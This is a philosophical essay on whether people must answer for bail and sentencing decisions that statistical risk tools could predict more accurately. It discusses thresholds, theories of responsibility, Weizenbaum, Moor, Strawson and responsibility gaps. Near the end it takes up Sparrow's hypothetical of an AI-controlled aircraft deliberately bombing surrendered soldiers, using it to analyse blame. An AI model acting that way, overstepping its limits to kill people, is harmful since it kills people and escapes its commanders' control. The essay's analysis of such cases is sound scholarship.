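# Moral responsibility and predictive accuracy: must a person answer for decisions that a machine could make more accurately?

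## The question and the terms it needs

After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for his trial at home or in jail. She needs to know, among other things, whether he would commit another offence or fail to return to court if she released him. Suppose a statistical tool predicts this better than she does. Its estimates are not always right, but over a few thousand defendants they are closer to what happens than hers are. The tool estimates a 40 per cent chance that this defendant will commit a new offence. The judge, who has read the file and watched him for a few minutes in the courtroom, would have put the chance lower and is inclined to release him.

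Whether she should defer to the number is partly a question about moral responsibility and partly one about predictive accuracy. Moral responsibility is, roughly, the relation between a person and her conduct that makes it appropriate to praise or blame her for it. Predictive accuracy is how closely predictions match what happens. When judges made all such predictions themselves, the same official made the forecast and answered for the result, but a tool supplies only the forecast. This raises the question of whether better forecasts settle who should decide, or whether a person must still bear responsibility for a decision such as sending someone to prison, even if that means less accuracy. The lost accuracy would harm defendants who would have been sent home under a better forecast, and victims who would have been spared.

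The tools at issue are statistical risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Two prominent American ones are COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product with scores from 1 to 10, and the Public Safety Assessment, which combines nine factors into a score. Judges consult such scores when deciding on bail and sentences, and parole boards consult them when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. The word "machine" slightly overstates how sophisticated most of these tools are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that most of the instruments now in use seem to rest on older statistical methods rather than on machine learning, and that the Public Safety Assessment is close to a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

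### Prediction and decision

A prediction is an estimate of a fact not yet known. A decision is a choice about what to do to someone, and it needs a judgement of what matters as well as a prediction. If the predicted risk is 40 per cent, for example, somebody still has to decide how high a risk is too high before choosing what to do.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study choices of this form, and pretrial release is one of their examples. One option is best if the probability of some event exceeds a threshold, the alternative is best if it does not, and the threshold depends on what is at stake. A stripped-down version of the judge's problem shows where a threshold comes from. Let p be the probability that the defendant will reoffend if released, R the harm of the new offence, and D the harm of jailing a man who would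 have stayed out of trouble. Releasing him carries an expected harm of p × R, and detaining him an expected harm of (1 − p) × D. Detention does less harm on average when

p > D / (D + R).

If the judge thinks a new offence is twice as bad as a needless detention, her threshold for detention is one third, and a defendant with an estimated 40 per cent risk of offending goes to jail. If she thinks a needless detention is twice as bad as a new offence, the threshold is two thirds, and the same defendant goes home. She accepts the tool's estimate in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because she weighs the two harms differently.

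Thresholds differ enormously between fields for the same reason. Dominitz and Manski mention an American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline that doctors should consider a preventive drug once a patient's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years passes 1.66 per cent. Few people would want to jail defendants at that level of predicted risk. The right threshold can also differ between defendants, since a month in jail harms a man with small children and a job more than a man with neither.

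When a tool answers "yes" or "no", it applies a threshold that someone chose. For a survey reported in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) turned COMPAS scores into bail advice by labelling scores of 1 to 5 "grant bail" and scores of 6 to 10 "deny bail". That was reasonable for a survey, but nothing in the scores required a cutoff between 5 and 6. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a threshold a normative matter rather than an empirical one. Choosing whether the tool predicts a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date similarly involves a judgement about which of these events matters.

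The separation is not complete. Dominitz and Manski show that a threshold that would be right for a correct statistical model can be wrong for one that leaves something out, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know how the tool errs. The judge may also care about things that a probability of reoffending doesn't capture, such as deterring other offenders or, at sentencing, giving the offender what he deserves. A perfect forecast would give every defendant a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold would not matter, but there would still be the question of whether a court may lock someone up for something he has not yet done.

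### What "responsible" can mean

"The judge is responsible" can mean several things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry sets two of them aside at the start. One is causal responsibility, as when a typing error in the file is responsible for a man's night in jail. The other is obligation, as in "it is the judge's responsibility to read the file". Neither by itself makes blame appropriate. The remaining sense is moral responsibility for what one has done, which philosophers have divided further.

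Most later writers start from the distinction between attributability and accountability that Gary Watson drew in his essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). An act is attributable to an agent when it is her own and reflects her judgement and values. Susan Wolf had objected that tracing a bad act to a person's values is a superficial way of holding her responsible, because it ignores how she came by those values. Watson replied that it is not superficial, since acts that flow from a person's values show where she stands on questions that matter. But he agreed with Wolf that people also make demands on one another and treat those who don't meet them worse, which raises a question of fairness. This second face of responsibility is accountability, the sense in which others can fittingly blame or sanction an agent for an act. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, says that a person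 is accountable for an act if others can fairly sanction her for it.

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third sense of responsibility, answerability, between attributability and accountability. An agent is answerable for an act when others can fittingly ask her to justify it. This is a request for her reasons, so it makes sense only where she could have had some. One can ask a short man what caused his height, but not ask him to justify it. A person may be responsible in one sense but not in another. A review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up the three senses by what each evaluates: character for attributability, judgement for answerability, and regard for accountability.

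The judge's decision can be attributable to her even if she is not accountable for it, or is much less accountable. Suppose that she detains the defendant because a possible victim matters more to her than the defendant's job and flat. The decision is hers and reflects what she values. Suppose too that the court gave her sixty files that morning and only four minutes for each. The severity is still her own, but it may be unfair to blame her for failing to see what a longer look would have shown.

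Answerability without accountability must be more common. Suppose she releases a man on good grounds and he robs a shop. The shopkeeper can fittingly ask her why the man was free, and she owes an answer. If her reasons hold up, she does not deserve blame, however bad the outcome. Antony Duff observes in *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* that those who hold someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer, so the shopkeeper has an obligation too.

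Philosophers disagree about whether there can be attributability without answerability. Shoemaker gives the example of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. He thinks her caring belongs to who she is but rests on no reasons, so there is no point in asking her to justify it. A judge might have a similar unreasoned tenderness for defendants who remind her of her brother, though if she released one of them, she would still have to answer for the release. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) doubts that the mother's caring is without reasons. A mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it, which suggests that a shared history serves as a reason. Smith also objects that the category is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer wants and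 does, but hardly anyone holds her responsible for it.

Smith goes further and denies that accountability is a separate kind of responsibility. Shoemaker had contrasted a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, which disappoints her, with a husband who has affairs, which makes his wife furious. He took the first man to be merely answerable and the second to be accountable. Smith replies that both men are answerable and that the second did something much worse. If the wife who got the flowers became furious, nothing about her husband or his conduct would have changed, so it would be odd if her anger made him responsible in a new sense. On Smith's view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and such cases differ in how serious the failure was.

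This disagreement matters less for the judge than one might expect. Even if Smith is right, asking the judge for her reasons is different from finding them so poor that she deserves a reprimand. Both parties also agree that others can properly blame a person only if she could have given reasons. What else an agent needs to qualify, and whether anything but a human being could, are larger questions.

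The law adds liability, a legal duty to pay or make good. Lima and colleagues phrase it as the claim that the agent "should compensate those harmed by the re-offense", and they note that the law can impose it regardless of moral responsibility. Under strict liability a party pays without being at fault, and under vicarious liability a party pays for what another did, as an employer may for an employee. So if a careful clerk enters a conviction under the wrong name and an innocent man spends a week in jail, the county may owe him money although nobody deserves blame. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable. Where the law shields judges from claims for damages, a judge who detained a man out of spite would deserve a great deal of blame but owe him nothing. A tool's owners can be in a similar position, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats such "ownership without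 liability" as one of the ways in which accountability and blame for algorithmic systems diverge.

### Three ways to divide the work

A court with a risk assessment tool can decide a case in three ways. In an unaided decision, the judge decides without a machine's recommendation. With an adopted recommendation, the machine makes a recommendation, and the judge decides whether to follow it and answers for the result. In an automated decision, the machine's output takes effect without a person judging the case. Lima and colleagues presented COMPAS as both an adviser and a decision-maker in their survey, but they invented the second role for the study. In the criminal courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a person makes the final decision whether or not a tool has produced a recommendation.

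Only the unaided decision and the automated decision force a choice between person and machine. In an unaided decision, a court that has a better predictor doesn't use it. In an automated decision, the court uses the predictor, and nobody judges whether a particular defendant should go to jail. Someone chose the threshold, perhaps years earlier, but never looked at that defendant's case. An adopted recommendation is meant to provide both the better forecast and a person who answers for the outcome. Where it does, much of the argument about whether accuracy should displace responsibility loses its force.

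Judges may not decide better once they have a tool, even if the tool is more accurate than judges working alone. The result depends on their overrides, which are decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation. A tool works only from recorded facts such as age and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that a judge may also notice things the record lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but may equally be swayed by a defendant's manner or her own tiredness. Overrides based on the missing information can improve on the tool, while those caused by such influences lose some of its accuracy. A judge who never overrides the tool has perhaps stopped deciding, and the arrangement then differs from an automated decision mainly in that a judge signs it.

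### Three claims that people run together

People who say that a machine should not send anyone to prison may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them without noticing. The weakest is that accuracy and responsibility are different properties, so a tool's greater accuracy does not make it, or anyone, responsible for what happens. A stronger claim is that some decisions need a responsible person. The strongest adds that this person must judge each case personally.

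One can accept that accuracy and responsibility differ and still deny that bail decisions need a responsible person. Someone might see pretrial release, like a screening programme, as a way to keep total harm down. She would want the most accurate predictor, a sensible threshold and a fund to compensate people jailed by mistake. She thinks that liability is enough here, and that having a person to blame would not justify any additional needless detentions or new crimes.

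One can also hold that imprisonment needs a responsible person but deny that she must look at every file. Suppose a chief judge adopts a tool for her whole county, sets the threshold at one third, publishes her reasons and undertakes to answer for every detention that results. The defendants receive automated decisions, but each of them can still ask her why. Lima and colleagues distinguish responsibility as authority, which means being in charge of a matter, from responsibility as task, which means having the job of carrying it out. A person with the authority can delegate the task, as the judge does here.

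The chief judge can tell the defendant why the county detains people with scores like his, but she cannot give him a reason specific to him, because she has never considered whether he should be among them. Those who require personal judgement think he is owed such a reason. Others think that a defensible policy, openly adopted by someone who answers for it, gives him all he can fairly ask for. They can add that reviewing each file will reduce accuracy whenever the judge's departures from the score are worse than the score. Someone who requires personal judgement must reject automated decisions, but can accept an unaided decision or an adopted recommendation if the judge who signs the order has made up her own mind about the defendant.

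## The argument that accuracy and responsibility are separate

Computer scientists were already arguing in the 1970s about whether a machine could do a judge's work. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was troubled that people who typed to it believed it was intelligent. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he reported that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum called the very asking of this question "a monstrous obscenity".

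### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

As Berry (2024) recounts in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and might even get some of them right. He objected that they would do so on "bases no human being should be willing to accept", and concluded that the limits on their use depend on what people ought to do with them.

That passage contains two arguments of different strength. The first is that nobody now knows how to make a computer wise, so nobody ought now to give it tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer apply if someone found out how. The second, which Weizenbaum meant to hold "always and necessarily", is that the grounds of a computer's decisions would remain foreign to human concerns however good the decisions were.

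McCarthy's hostile review, "An Unreasonable Book", listed what he took to be the main points of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) accepted one of them as his own, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He claimed that a computer would learn about the world through a different experience from a human being's, and that its intelligence would therefore stay alien to some human affairs. He denied having put any limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

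McCarthy (1976) answered two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, that people who can neither see nor hear arrive at a view of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, even though their experience differs enormously. This counter-example is weaker than he needed, because such people still have bodies, families and a great deal to lose.

The more useful disagreement was about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but does the patient terrible harm, and that a patient treated by a machine would come to regard himself as an object. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This wording is important because if "cure" covers everything that matters to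 the patient, a treatment with good results on every count has nothing wrong with it. Weizenbaum's fear about the patient's self-image fits this view, since a damaged self-image is another bad result to measure, but his claim about unacceptable bases would still apply if every result were good.

Neither Weizenbaum nor McCarthy changed his position much. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, wrote that the book was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. In an email to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change his review, which Weizenbaum thought needed correcting. Ten years later McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, still set no limit on what a program might understand. He wrote that a program might one day know more about humans than humans do, just as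 humans know more about dogs than dogs do. He added that this was "just an opinion" and that he did not think the problem was ready to be worked on.

Weizenbaum also had a more modest rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, remembers him offering to a working group on ethics in 1979: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy had already agreed to a very similar rule. But it doesn't rule out using computers for bail decisions, since most people think that somebody ought to decide who waits for trial in jail. To keep computers out of the courtroom, Weizenbaum needed the stronger claim that some things are right for a person to do but wrong for a machine to do, even if the machine does them equally well.

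### Moor's division of the question

In 1979 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that both the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence and its critics were too sure of themselves. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's pioneers, had announced in 1958 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future", while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus considered further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor argued that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical matter, and that for most kinds nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. The first claim has held up better than the second.

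Moor first answered the objection that computers don't decide anything. He distinguished a narrow sense of deciding, which is just selecting something, such as a card, from a broad sense that includes working out the options and weighing them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring as it played, until it beat a champion. Moor counted that as deciding in the broad sense. (This is looser than the sense of "decision" that matters for bail, since a checkers program never has to judge whether winning is worthwhile.) Another objection is that the people using the computer are the ones who really decide. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power. People can also give a computer the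 power to decide.

Moor argued that the way to check a decision-maker's competence depends on how clear the standards are. A man who bets on horses can be judged by his record, and if he keeps picking winners, nobody cares whether he can explain his choices. There is no list of correct grades to check a professor's grades against, so they are judged by the reasons for them. Moor thought that a computer could pass this second test as well. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, could explain how it had reached a conclusion, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Judicial decisions are also judged by their reasons, he said, and it is at least conceivable that a computer would one day justify them superbly. In reply to Weizenbaum's argument about the alien, Moor said that lacking information is not the same as lacking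 competence, since a computer may be very good at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never has one.

A bail decision falls between the bettor's and the professor's. It is fairly clear whether a released defendant commits a new offence, though a court never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. There is no similarly clear answer to whether the risk was worth taking.

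Moor then rejected three rules for limiting the role of computers in decisions. The first would bar computers from decisions that people want to make themselves, but if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, the doctor's pleasure in diagnosing would be a poor reason to refuse them. The second would bar computers wherever people are more competent, but it may be worth losing some competence to spare people dull or dangerous work. The third, which he thought the most reasonable, would require that people always be able to override the computer. Moor wrote that if computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took back control, there would be a moral case for not letting people override them.

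He did accept one limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals or the priorities among them, because we want computers to work for our ends and have no further ends by which to check a change in these. He also held that a computer is causally responsible for its decisions but not morally or legally responsible: "One cannot sue a computer." People therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how anyone has shown it, and why, given their values, it is better for a computer to decide than a person. He worried that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

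A training slide that apparently dates from the same year has a much stricter conclusion. Its argument is that a computer must never make a management decision because "a computer can never be held accountable". The slide is usually attributed to IBM, but the evidence is thin. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), the image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, posted by someone who said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. The original was among their father's work papers until a flood destroyed it in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. The argument depends on an unstated premise, that only something that can be held accountable may make the decision. Moor agreed that a computer cannot be held accountable but would have rejected this premise, because he thought people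 could hand over a decision and remain responsible for doing so.

### The argument in steps

Neither Weizenbaum nor Moor laid out the separation argument in order, but both could probably have accepted this version of it.

1. Predictive accuracy is a relation between predictions and what later happens. It does not depend on who or what made the predictions.
2. Moral responsibility for a decision is a relation between an agent and what she did. It depends on whether she chose and could have had reasons for choosing, and not on whether her forecast came true.
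3. So accuracy can change while responsibility stays as it was, and responsibility can change while accuracy stays as it was.
4. A decision about a defendant also needs a weighting of the harms on either side, and no forecast supplies one.
5. Therefore a tool's greater accuracy does not by itself show that the tool is responsible for a detention, that anyone else is, or that the tool should decide.

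One can test the third step by holding accuracy fixed while changing who decides. Suppose two courts use the same tool on the same kind of defendants. In the first, a judge reads each file, looks at the score, thinks it over and detains everyone whose score is above 0.5. In the second, software issues the same orders. Both courts jail the same people, so they are equally accurate by any measure. But a defendant in the first court can ask the judge why she detained him. In the second court nobody considered him, so he can at most ask whoever adopted the software why the county has such a policy.

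Accuracy can also change while the judge stays the same. If her court replaces its tool with a better one, she works as before but detains a somewhat different set of people and makes fewer mistakes. She is answerable for these decisions to the same degree as for her earlier ones.

Accountability is a little less separate from accuracy. If the judge learned that the old tool did hardly better than chance and kept using it, people would have a reason to blame her that they would not have if she had relied on a good one. When she explains her decision, she has to include what she knew about the tool's accuracy. A judge who refuses to look at a good tool may be right to refuse, but she also has to answer for refusing.

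This does not refute the third step, but it shows that the conclusion gives little support to those who want a person to decide. A car buyer can agree that colour and brakes are separate matters and still care only about the brakes. Similarly, someone can accept all five steps and still think that a bail system should aim only for accuracy, with a sensible weighting.

### Who answers for the weighting

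A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. The threshold for detention is D/(D + R), where D is the harm of a needless detention and R is the harm of a new offence. Suppose that an accurate tool gives a defendant a score of 0.6. He is released if D = 3 and R = 1, because the threshold is 0.75, but detained if D = R, because the threshold is then 0.5.

Suppose that 200 defendants a year have that score. If the tool is as accurate as supposed, about 120 of them would reoffend if released and 80 would not. With D = 3 and R = 1, releasing them all does 120 units of harm and detaining them all does 240, so the first court releases them. With both harms set at 1, releasing them does 120 and detaining them does 80, so the second court detains them, even though the two courts agree about every fact. A defendant in the second court is in jail partly because the tool gave him 0.6 and partly because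 somebody decided that a needless detention is no worse than a new offence. He can ask that person to defend the decision.

Under Moor's rule, a human has to decide how to weigh liberty against safety, because that weighting is a priority among basic values. Moor thought the rule would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. The example suggests that it restricts them more than he supposed. Every automated detention requires a figure for the ratio of D to R. Nearly everyone has long valued both liberty and safety, but a court can't tell from that whether D is three times R or equal to it.

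A different worry is that people cannot reserve value judgments for themselves, even if they want to. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that Moor's limit is impossible to follow because values are intertwined with a computer's decisions. Suppose, for example, that a programmer asks for a bail tool that answers "detain" or "release" and makes as few mistakes as possible. The request is natural and sounds purely technical, but counting all mistakes equally is itself a choice of weighting, which the programmer may make without noticing. It sets D equal to R, so a tool that makes the fewest mistakes will detain everyone whose risk is above 0.5.

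If Johnson is right, putting a person in charge of "the values" and leaving the rest to engineers is not enough. A county can still answer for the weighting by finding out what the programmer did and either changing it or defending it. But a court that asks only how accurate its tool is may not look into this.

Writers on risk assessment often complain that most instruments have only poor to moderate accuracy. In *Risk-Based Sentencing and Predictive Accuracy*, Ryberg (2020) points out that it is often very unclear what this implies about using them. He argues that a new tool can be more accurate than the current ones even though courts should not introduce it, and that a less accurate tool can be morally preferable.

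Invented figures for bail show one way this could happen. Out of 1,000 defendants, the old tool leads to 50 needless detentions and 150 releases that end in a new offence, or 200 mistakes in all. The new tool leads to 120 needless detentions and 60 bad releases, or 180 in all, so it is more accurate. But if a needless detention does 3 units of harm and a bad release does 1, the old tool's mistakes do 300 units of harm and the new tool's do 420. A court might be able to fix this by raising the new tool's threshold for detention, if the manufacturer allows it. A court might also reasonably reject a more accurate tool for reasons unrelated to its mistakes, for example if the extra accuracy came from using the criminal record of the defendant's brother.

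### Three hundred wrongful detentions

Someone who favours the machine can concede all of this and choose a better example. Suppose that the judges of a large county, working alone, detain 900 people a year who would have stayed out of trouble if released. A machine would detain only 600 such people, and the defendants it released would commit no more and no less crime than those the judges release. These figures are invented, and how much real tools improve accuracy is an empirical question. But a county in this position would need to justify 300 more wrongful detentions a year if it kept leaving the decisions to judges alone.

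The weighting can't justify keeping the judges, because crime is the same either way. The judges do 300 × D more harm than the machine whatever R is, and D is surely more than zero. The figures in the last example don't help either, since the new tool there reduced one kind of mistake by increasing the other. If there is a reason to keep the judges, it must be that having a person decide is valuable enough to justify what those 300 people go through. Those people would also have trouble making use of having a person decide, because none of them can prove that he would have behaved himself, and so none can show the judge that she was wrong about him.

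On an instrumental view, responsibility matters only for its effects. It makes people careful, helps to find faults, and settles who must pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises several practical questions of this kind, such as how to prevent future problems and who is liable to punishment or compensation. An instrumentalist will keep the judges only if having them prevents at least as much harm as it causes, which she can try to estimate. Perhaps a machine for which nobody answers is more likely to go wrong unnoticed, say because the police change how they record arrests. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that in any year, the fault would have to cause 3,000 additional wrongful detentions to cancel the machine's advantage (0.1 × 3,000 = 300). That is a lot, though it might be possible in a very large county. It would probably be cheaper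 to pay someone to check the machine every month, and an instrumentalist would have no objection, because she wants whatever arrangement does the least harm.

Others think it matters in itself that a responsible person decides. The University of Oxford's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer might come to "know" that killing is wrong, but without consciousness or pain it could not grasp the full weight of the reason not to kill. The essay claims that computers' decisions differ in kind from a moral agent's, because someone whom a moral agent harms can say that the agent wronged him. It does not predict that computers' decisions will be morally worse. On this view, the man in the second court, the one with the overnight software, has lost something even if a judge would have jailed him too. Nobody weighed his freedom against the risk and found it less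 important, so he has nobody to whom he can object that his freedom mattered more.

This view explains Weizenbaum's point better than the talk of alien intelligence does, but it is hard to say how much accuracy we should give up for it. Suppose that 6,000 defendants a year would stay out of trouble if released. Then each of them has a 15 per cent chance of being wrongly detained if judges decide and a 10 per cent chance if the machine does. A defendant in this group might well choose the machine if he were asked before his hearing. It would be strange to tell him that he must accept a risk of jail five percentage points higher so that, if he is jailed, someone will have wronged him.

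A defender can say that the good lies in another person having to take your freedom seriously, and that all 6,000 people get this, including the great majority who go home. I think this describes a real good, but it doesn't show that the good is worth 300 needless detentions, and a defender doesn't have to claim that it is. She can think that a responsible decision is valuable in itself and that a county should accept three needless detentions for it but not 300. Only someone who thinks that jailing a person by machine is always wrong can ignore the number of needless detentions, and she has to give that reason to the 300 people detained.

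The example assumes that the county must choose between an unaided decision and an automated one, but a judge could also adopt the machine's recommendation. If she followed it every time, the county would have 600 wrongful detentions and a person who signed for each of them. It is less certain whether she would really have decided anything, but a judge can think for herself and still agree with good advice. If she has asked Moor's questions about the tool, considered whether the weighting is right and looked for anything unusual about the defendant, she can adopt the recommendation as her own and explain why.

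Suppose the judge sometimes overrides the machine and, with crime still equal, her overrides free 100 people whom it would have wrongly detained and wrongly detain 250 whom it would have released. The county then has 750 wrongful detentions, 150 fewer than when the judges worked alone and 150 more than with the machine alone. Having a person decide therefore adds 150 wrongful detentions instead of 300, and it would add none if her overrides prevented more wrongful detentions than they caused.

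## Whether responsibility requires a human being who can be held to account

Suppose a county lets a machine decide whom to detain, to spare 300 people a year from being jailed needlessly. It still jails 600 others needlessly, and any of them can ask who is responsible. Since the machine selected them, they may wonder whether it could be responsible and, if it can't, whether anybody is.

Suppose the county's tool retrains itself every month on new court records and has learned to rate people who miss a hearing and then move house as likely to offend again. In the spring a flood closes the courthouse for three days, and the records list everyone with a hearing on those days as absent. One of them also has to leave his flooded flat. When the police later arrest him over a minor matter, he fits the pattern, so the tool scores him at 0.7 instead of 0.2 and the software orders his detention. He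 loses his job during the six weeks it takes a lawyer to find the mistake, though unlike most of the 600, he can show that something went wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which Kiener (2024) calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, combines them: an agent is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely decide and choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. A judge who jailed the man affected by the flood because his record looked in order would lack some of this knowledge. Her ignorance would excuse her unless she ought to have known better, for example because she had experienced the flood herself that week.

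John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the best-known account of control, which drops the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. Suppose a judge detains a man for her own reasons, unaware that a corrupt clerk would have altered the order if she had written "release". The man was going to jail whatever she wrote, yet she seems fully responsible for jailing him. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the mechanism that actually produced the act, roughly the deliberation or habit behind it. The agent has the right kind of control if this mechanism is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

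Moderate responsiveness requires a mechanism to be receptive to reasons and weakly reactive to them. It is receptive if an agent using it would recognise reasons, some of them moral, across a range of imagined situations and in a pattern that another person could understand. It is weakly reactive if, in at least one situation, she would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on that reason. Reactivity is the weaker requirement because people who see a good reason and ignore it are still responsible. A mechanism is the agent's own if she has come, usually while growing up, to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame.

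A table of points gives a different score when the number of past convictions changes, so it responds to something a judge would count as a reason. But it would give the same score if the defendant were the only person looking after his dying mother, because the table has no row for her. A large language model does better because it can bring up the mother when given the whole file, and it can change its recommendation when someone mentions the flood. If only the pattern of its answers matters, such a model may already be sufficiently receptive and reactive to reasons.

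Ownership is harder to establish, because training can make a model write that it takes responsibility for a detention, and different training would have made it write the opposite. People also dispute whether the model knows what it is doing. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) doubts that machines have the mental states that blame requires. He notes that critics have long argued that a program has no beliefs or desires of its own, and that the most successful systems don't solve problems as people do. Even a machine with a humanlike mind might lack any sensitivity to moral reasons. His examples were chess computers and facial recognition, which don't produce text about morality. Because language models do, the doubt about them has to rest on whether they understand what they write.

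### Strawson on resentment

P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) starts from how people feel when someone hurts them. If a man treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether he slipped or did it out of contempt, but you resent him only for the contempt, because resentment is a response to the attitude his act expressed towards you. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes, and they include gratitude, hurt feelings, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about one's own conduct. On his account, regarding someone as responsible largely means being ready to respond to him in these ways, and people don't first need proof that he has free will.

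Strawson distinguished two kinds of reason for giving up resentment. Sometimes we learn that the person who harmed us didn't know he was doing it, or that somebody pushed him. We then stop resenting what he did but still treat him as a responsible person. In other cases we learn that he is a small child or has a severe mental disorder. We may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We can still be kind to him, but we don't argue with him as an equal.

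The county takes the objective attitude when it corrects its tool. Technicians find the faulty pattern, remove the flood days from the data and check that the scores fall. Nobody reproaches the tool, although the jailed man might well swear at it. Tollon (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, observes that people may feel frustrated with AI systems that don't meet their expectations. Danaher gives the example of Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British television comedy, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Such frustration does not make the machine responsible.

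Gary Watson, developing Strawson's view, argued that blame is a kind of address, which makes sense only if the other party can understand the demand behind it. For blame of a machine to make sense, the machine would have to understand that the person it judged is accusing it of disregarding him, and not only that its score was wrong. It would also have to be capable of being moved by the accusation because that person matters to it. A risk assessment tool can't do either. A language model could write a better apology than most officials, but it learned how from people who apologised, and it might produce the same words whether or not it felt regret. Its apology is therefore much weaker evidence of regret than the same words from a judge, though that doesn't prove it feels none.

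### How a responsibility gap opens

If the machine is not responsible, we naturally look for a person who is, but Matthias argues that with learning machines we may not find one. He begins with machines that don't learn. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what the machine will do, and so passes control of it to the operator. The operator is then responsible for harm the machine does while working as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for harm it does when it departs from the specification. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is implicit. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

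Matthias then imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually achieve the shortest average waits, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. He concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible.

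Matthias thinks that programmers have gradually been losing control. A programmer who writes ordinary code can read every line of it. A system that reasons from stored rules applies them in an order she didn't set, but she can still inspect and correct each rule. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that she can't interpret, so she can only test its behaviour. If it goes on learning in use, the tests soon go out of date, and it improves partly by making errors. Having a human expert check each output would restore control, but Matthias points out that people often want such machines precisely where no expert is available. Society must either do without them, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control to be responsible for the harm they cause.

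The flooded man's case fits this description, but many real courts don't. A table of nine factors doesn't change between Monday and Friday, and a company that keeps its formula secret still knows what the formula is. Matthias also dismisses statistical foresight too quickly. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But if an official adopts a tool that will needlessly jail a tenth of the 6,000 defendants who would stay out of trouble, she can foresee that about 600 people will be needlessly jailed, even though she can't name them. It is fitting to ask her to justify taking that risk.

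Sparrow (2007) makes the argument more sharply in *Killer Robots*, which applies it to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would take a lot of resources. He holds that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, since otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and he asks who could be responsible for these.

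The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If it learns from experience and makes its own choices, blaming them for those choices is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less control he has over whom it kills, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame him.

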